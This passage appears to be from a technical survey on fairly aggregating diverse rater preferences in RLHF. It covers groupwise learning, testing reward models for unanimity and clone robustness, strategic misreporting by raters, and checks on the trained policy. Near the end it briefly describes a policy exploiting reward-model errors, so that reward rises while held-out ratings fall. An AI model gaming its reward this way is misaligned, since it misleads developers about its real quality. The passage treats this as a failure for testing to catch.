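Groupwise learning from human feedback, which Brodkey and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is designed to serve every group nearly as well as a policy chosen for that group alone. The groups are fixed in advance and may overlap. Overlap makes the problem hard because a woman over 45 belongs to at least two groups but gets one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would solve this, but 20 groups can have about a million combinations, most with hardly any raters.

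The algorithm works on one prompt with a fixed list of responses. Each group has a weight and a specialist, which is a set of probabilities for the responses. A user's policy is a mixture of the specialists for the groups they belong to. During training, each user compares one pair of responses. In the active version, one response comes from the user's current policy and the other is a random alternative. The specialists for the user's groups then shift towards the winning response, and specialists that do better than the current mixture gain weight. The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds.

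The guarantee concerns the margin by which a rival could beat the final policy, meaning the rival's win rate minus its loss rate. With probability 1 − δ, no single policy offered to a whole group beats the final policy among that group's members by more than

8 · √(*R* · *H* / (*T* · *p*)) + 8 · *R* · *H* / (*T* · *p*)

*T* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the group's share of the population. *R* is the number of responses minus one if the method chooses pairs actively, and the number of possible pairs if it draws them at random. For *K* groups,

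*H* = τ + log(*K* · (1 + ½ · log(*T* + 1))) + log(2*K*/δ)

where τ is the KL limit. When the limit doesn't bind and the reference model writes all responses equally often, τ is the logarithm of the number of responses. For four responses, two groups, active sampling and 95% confidence, a group with 40% of the population gets these guarantees:

| Comparisons | Largest possible margin | Rival's win rate at that margin |
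|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 53% |

With 10,000 comparisons the guarantee is nearly useless, since a rival could still win 84% of the time. A million comparisons for a single prompt make it useful. The size of the group matters more than the number of groups. At a million comparisons, the bound for a group with 1% of the population is 0.43, and raising the number of groups from two to 100 increases it only to 0.60. The number of responses matters a great deal, since with 1,000 instead of four, the bound for the 40% group exceeds 1 and so excludes nothing.

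Converting a margin into a loss of utility requires the Bradley–Terry model with a known η. If a group's members disagree, the guarantee has the same distortion factor as Nash learning. For group B at η = 5, this bound ensures a utility of only 0.17 out of a possible 0.50, even with a million comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues' other bound, described in the previous section, is tighter when members agree. Everyone in group B prefers V, so that bound guarantees 0.43. The method therefore gives stronger guarantees when people are grouped by taste.

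Protecting every named group doesn't protect everyone equally. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user, in which one group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. A policy that serves only the second kind well gives each group half of its achievable utility but gives the whole population only a third. Adding a group that contains everyone solves this problem, but the guarantee still covers only the average within each group.

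They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 Americans, treating the ratings as utilities between 0 and 1. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little expertise in coffee, parents, and people who work from home. Each person in the training sample contributed one simulated comparison, and the ratings of people outside that sample were used to measure utility. For each group, they divided the utility of the best single policy for that group by the utility the group actually got, and they recorded the worst group's ratio in each run.

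| Method | Mean ratio for the worst group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| A random coffee for everyone | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

A ratio of 1.08 means the worst-off group got about 93% of what it could have had, compared with 78% under Nash learning. Serving coffees at random also protected the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everybody. Older people, women and novices tended to disagree with the population as a whole, so moving towards the most popular coffees made them worse off. Letting Nash learning move further from the random policy improved the result for the whole population but worsened it for those three groups.

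The gain over a random coffee is small, though statistically clear. In a companion study, a language model playing different personas rated six answers, two of them wrong, to the question of why the sky is blue. There the ratios were 1.07 for groupwise learning, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random answer. The theory can't explain these successes. With about 3,000 comparisons, the bound on the margin for the older coffee drinkers is above 1, so the method performed far better than its guarantee.

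Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because they disagreed with the majority, which made personalisation look more useful than it would be for arbitrary groups. They compared the method only with methods that give everyone the same policy, so the experiments show the value of knowing a user's groups but not an advantage over other ways of using that knowledge. The ratios also depend on counting the lowest rating as zero utility. The experiments differ most from a chatbot in that the method chooses from a list of responses. A developer could use it to choose among a few finished models or answering styles, but the method would need a way to apply what it learns from one prompt to others before it could train a model to write open-ended text.

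## Testing the aggregated model

The guarantees in earlier sections apply to procedures. A good procedure can still produce a bad model from an unlucky set of comparisons, so the developer has to test the finished model. An outside reviewer can ask for the same tests.

### Welfare on held-out ratings

Before training, the developer sets some raters aside, as Brodkey and colleagues did with some of their coffee drinkers. The developer must not use their answers to fit the reward model, tune its settings or choose among finished models. After training, these raters score the policy's responses, and the developer computes the chosen welfare function and each group's average utility. Holding back only comparisons rather than raters is a weaker test, because the same people would supply both the training and test data.

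*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) notes that most work on diverse preferences reports accuracy or average reward instead. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The table shows three reward models for the running example, assuming raters always pick the response they value more.

| Model's ranking | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Overall accuracy | Average utility of top response |
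|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, S, U, V | 83% | 17% | 57% | 0.65 |
| S, T, U, V | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| S, V, U, T | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |

Replacing the first model with the second raises accuracy from 57% to 60% but lowers average utility from 0.65 to 0.60. Accuracy counts every pair equally, regardless of how much the raters care about it.

Gowaikar and colleagues propose measuring how unequally a model's errors fall across raters, using the Gini index, the Atkinson index and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted rater. These measures reveal problems that an overall average hides, but they only assess prediction accuracy. The third model in the table predicts both groups equally well, so it would get a perfect score on all of them, even though its top response, S, is worth 1.00 to group A and nothing to group B.

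The measures also require a record of who made each comparison. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several widely used datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, don't identify the raters. A reviewer who has only such data can't run this check by group.

Each group's result needs an uncertainty interval, whose width depends largely on the number of raters in that group. Suppose the developer compares two policies whose difference in utility has a standard deviation of 0.30 across raters. With 300 test raters drawn at random, a group with 5% of the population supplies about 15. The 95% interval is then ±0.15 for that group and ±0.03 for the population. Recruiting 150 raters from the small group and 150 from everyone else narrows the small group's interval to ±0.05. The population's interval widens only to ±0.05, provided the developer weights the two groups by their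 true shares.

Noise also makes the worst-off group look worse than it is. If 20 groups have the same true welfare and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the lowest estimate will on average be 0.06 too low. Noise exaggerates the gap between best and worst even more. One of Gowaikar and colleagues' datasets has 22 raters. If a model predicted all 22 with 70% accuracy and the test used 100 comparisons from each, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than 17 percentage points. Training adds randomness too, so Gowaikar and colleagues trained each model five times.

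Averages by group can hide losses within a group. Wojtowicz and colleagues plotted the welfare of each of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Some were worse off than under a coin toss, both under pooled RLHF and under the policy with the highest average welfare. Setting a minimum welfare for everyone removed the largest losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for that drop. These figures rely on preferences that the researchers fitted to the same people's choices, so they would not reveal errors in the fit, though held-out ratings could.

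### Varying the weights, units and groups

Held-out ratings can't show which distributional weights are right, or whether a rating of 0.50 means the same thing to every rater. The developer can instead vary the assumptions about both and report how far they can move before the chosen policy changes.

In the running example, T has the highest weighted average as long as a member of group B counts between 0.375 and 2 times as much as a member of group A (as shown in the section on welfare functions). Some common ways of normalising utilities imply a weight outside that range. With equal weights, T also has the highest average if group B makes up between 20% and 57% of the population.

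The developer should vary the assumptions together as well as one at a time. T remains the choice if only group B's weight is changed to 1.5 or only its share is raised to 50%, but making both changes selects U.

How the groups are defined matters most for rules that protect the worst-off group. Suppose half of group B values S, T, U and V at 0, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, and the other half values them at 0, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.20. Group B's averages are the same as before, so T still has the highest overall average. But if the developer treats the halves as separate groups, maximin switches from V to U, because V gives one half only 0.20. Minimax regret still selects U, though U's largest regret rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

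The raters may also differ from the users in ways that the developer can't describe. Opocher reviews two attempts to handle this in treatment choice. Adjaho and Christensen let the average effect in the target population differ from the trial's by up to a fixed amount. In their main result, this lowers the worst-case welfare of every rule equally, so the best rule stays the best. Kido allows for a different kind of shift, which can change the ranking of rules. A developer therefore can't assume that unknown differences between raters and users will leave the best rule unchanged.

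A narrow range is a warning even if the chosen policy is right. If T remained the best response only for weights between 0.9 and 1.1, the developer would have to justify a weight within that range, which few people could do.

### Preferences that every rater shares

If every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model should give it the higher score, a condition called unanimity or Pareto optimality. A pooled model that scores each response separately meets this condition because its ranking follows the Borda score. Real reward models, however, compute scores from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give the lower score to the response that every rater prefers.

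The example below adapts a construction from Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough. Group A, 60% of raters, cares only about detail, and group B cares only about warmth. The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair of responses.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
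|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | −15 | 0.49 |
| Memo | 1 | −4 | 0.23 |
| Reply | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Improved reply | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The improved reply has more detail and warmth than the plain reply, so every rater prefers it, but it gets the lower reward. The fitted weights are −0.058 on detail and −0.072 on warmth, so the model lowers the reward for both qualities even though no rater dislikes either.

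The groups disagree about the other five pairs, which largely determine the fit. Because group A is the majority, the fit improves when the report and the memo get higher rewards than the replies. But the majority is only 60% on each pair, so it also improves when the gaps are modest, with the report about twice as far above the plain reply as the memo is. Rewarding detail alone would put the report 10 times as far above the plain reply as the memo, and penalising warmth alone would put it 3.75 times as far. Rewarding detail while penalising warmth gives a ratio between these two. The fit gets close to 2 only by penalising both detail and warmth. This reverses the order of the two replies, but they differ so little that the mistake adds only 0.007 to the loss, compared with scoring them equally.

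Ge and colleagues show that the problem affects a wide class of training losses, not just the logistic loss. Training on majority labels doesn't solve it. They prove that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences if it must output a weighted sum of features and uses only the winner of each majority vote. They propose a rule that does always respect them, which fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most majority wins, among those that a weighted sum can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule works for a fixed list of responses when the developer knows or can estimate the majority and unanimous preferences among them.

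Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. The proof for polynomials fixes the degree first and then constructs a set of responses on which unanimity fails, so it doesn't show how often large reward models fail in practice. They also give a condition under which weighted sums do respect unanimity. Roughly, the condition is that the compared responses differ equally in every direction of the feature space. In the example, one response in most pairs had much more detail and much less warmth than the other, so adding pairs that differ in only one quality should help.

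In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's weighted sum and look for the smallest total slack that makes the scores satisfy the axioms. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No weight can put the middle response first, but with a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to its score raises it to 2.001, above the highest score of 2. With slack, the scores can always satisfy unanimity. They can also match the majority on every pair if majority preferences contain no cycle, and put first any response that beats each of the others by majority vote.

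Only responses in the data have slack, so the model scores a new response by the weighted sum alone, which can still violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore offer a second method that also penalises the weighted sum's mistakes. On one dataset it produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with the same features, so most remained.

Passing these tests doesn't make a model fair. In the example, a weight of 1 on detail and 0 on warmth satisfies unanimity and agrees with the majority on every pair. It also ranks the report first, which is group B's least favourite response.

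A reviewer can test a real reward model by collecting pairs on which all the raters agreed and counting how many the model reverses. Panels should be fairly large, because even when ten raters all agree, up to 26% of the population could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common, but they argue that a model that reverses a unanimous preference fails to reflect the strongest agreement raters can express.

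### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often writes the same answer in several slightly different ways. Each version counts as a separate opponent in the Borda score, so the number of versions can change the ranking.

If T is group B's second choice in the running example, T scores 0.625 and S scores 0.575. If the model also generates three paraphrases of T, T ties with each of them, while S beats each of them 60% of the time. T's score falls to 0.571 and S's rises to 0.586, so S ranks first. T, the better response, now ranks below S because the model generated too many versions of it, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

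Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, repair the fit by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space of features and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. If the space is a square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, for a total of 0.42, close to the 0.375 the original had alone.

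Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, and the fitted scores rank responses by weighted win rate. In the example with T, the four versions would together have roughly the weight of one response, and T would return to first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if every rater values similar responses similarly, adding a copy changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount when the copy is close enough to the original.

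Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions of romance, but it favoured art after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit hardly changed. The researchers say this single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

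The repair also depends on how the developer measures distance. If the features capture wording better than meaning, two paraphrases may look far apart. An unusual response can get a large weight because no other response is near it. A reviewer can run a simpler test by adding paraphrases of a few responses, refitting the reward model and checking whether the ranking of the other responses changes.

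### Raters who misreport

If the welfare function is explicit, raters can work out how their answers affect the result, and therefore how to manipulate it. In the running example, a developer who maximises average reported utility chooses T. If the members of group A said that T was worth 0.80 to them instead of 0.95, T's reported average would fall to 0.56 and S would win with 0.60. Each member of group A would gain 0.05 and each member of group B would lose 0.20. Raters who only make comparisons can exaggerate a preference by making the same choice every time, because the developer infers strong preferences from consistent choices.

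Rules that protect the worst-off can be especially easy to manipulate. Park and colleagues describe raters who divide 100% between two answers. The rule takes the lowest figure any rater gives each answer, then rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. If one rater wants a 60–40 split and all the others want 20–80, honest reports produce 33–67. But if the first rater reports 87–13, the lowest figures become 20% and 13%, which rescale to about 60–40, the split that rater wanted. This works no matter how many other raters there are.

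Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single dishonest rater can make a method that maximises estimated average welfare almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a taste for a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method (one where no rater can ever gain by misreporting) achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof turns the learning problem into an election and applies a classic theorem, which shows that the only strategyproof rules are those that always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options.

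Typical results may be much better than the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, the strategyproof rule described earlier, can also lose almost all of the achievable welfare. But they found that it lost only a limited fraction on data about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The worst case requires a small group to care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, and the researchers did not find that pattern in these data.

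Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature and uses the median. Suppose five raters' weights on bluntness are −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater reports 40 instead of 4, the mean rises to 8.2 but the median stays at 1. That rater can move the median only by reporting a weight below 1, which lowers the median further from the rater's true weight. The method is approximately strategyproof if the policy can vary each feature independently, for example by becoming blunter without becoming shorter. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

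The median ignores how strongly people feel, which can lower welfare. If 70% of raters put a weight of +1 on a feature and 30% put −4, the median is +1 but the mean is −0.5. The method would then add a feature that lowers average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best one as the number of raters and comparisons grows, but that result must exclude populations like this one.

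Payments can remove the incentive without this loss. Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the harm their report does to everyone else. Suppose three members of group A and two of group B report their utilities. If everyone is honest, T wins and nobody pays, because T would still win if any one of them were left out. One member of group A could make S win by exaggerating. The other four would lose 0.30 in total, so the exaggerator would pay 0.30 to gain 0.05.

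The mechanism doesn't stop people from acting together. If all three members of group A claim to value S 0.30 more than T, S wins, and it would still win if any one of them left, so none of them pays anything. The developer also needs the power to charge raters and a way to express utility in money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could use taxes or a company could adjust raters' pay. Neither seems practical for ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers.

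A reviewer can directly measure a group's incentive to misreport by having the developer replace that group's reports with the false reports that would help it most, retrain a small model, and calculate how much the group gains and the others lose. The risk of misreporting is probably low for paid raters with no stake in the result, and higher for political topics and public feedback buttons.

### The trained policy

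A reward model can pass all these checks and still produce a bad policy, because a low λ magnifies small differences in reward, as the first section showed. Suppose 52% of raters prefer one response to another, but sampling error leads the reward model to estimate 49%. The table shows how often the trained policy writes the response most raters prefer if the reference model writes the two equally often.

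| Price of moving from the reference model (λ) | Correct estimate, 52% | Wrong estimate, 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 12% |

An error of three percentage points in the reward model changes the policy's response probabilities by three points when λ = 1 and by 86 points when λ = 0.02. Even with the correct estimate, the policy at λ = 0.02 almost never produces the response that 48% of raters prefer, an outcome called preference collapse.

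Stronger optimisation can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities in the pooled fit. If raters always pick the response they value more, and the pairs in training resemble those in use, the model has the same average effect as copying a random rater each time, so raters gain nothing by lying. They can gain by lying when a policy is trained to maximise the reward, because a few false reports can change which response it nearly always writes.

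Whether collapse is a fault depends on the welfare function. In the running example, a developer who maximises average utility should want the policy to write T every time. Under maximin or minimax regret over groups, the best policy may be a mixture of responses, and always writing the same one is then a fault. The developer should therefore state the intended mixture before testing.

To test the policy, the developer samples many responses to each prompt and asks held-out raters from every group to score them. If 100 samples contain no response of the kind a minority prefers, the developer can be 95% confident that the policy produces such responses less than 3% of the time. The raters should score fresh responses from the trained policy, because it may produce responses unlike any in the original data. Repeating the test at several values of λ shows whether more training still helps. If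 the reward keeps rising while the held-out ratings fall, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model.

### Checklist

| Check | What to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out welfare | Average utility by group, with intervals, from raters not used in training | Accuracy rises while welfare falls, or a group loses |
| Sensitivity | The weights, units, population shares and groupings that leave the choice unchanged | The choice changes within a range that reasonable people would accept |
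| Unanimity | The share of unanimous pairs that the reward model reverses | Reversals persist with large panels of raters |
| Near-duplicates | Rewards before and after adding paraphrases | Other responses change order |
| Misreporting | The gain to a group from its most useful false reports | The group gains noticeably at others' expense |
| Trained policy | Held-out ratings and the mixture of responses at several values of λ | Reward rises while ratings fall, or the mixture misses its stated target |
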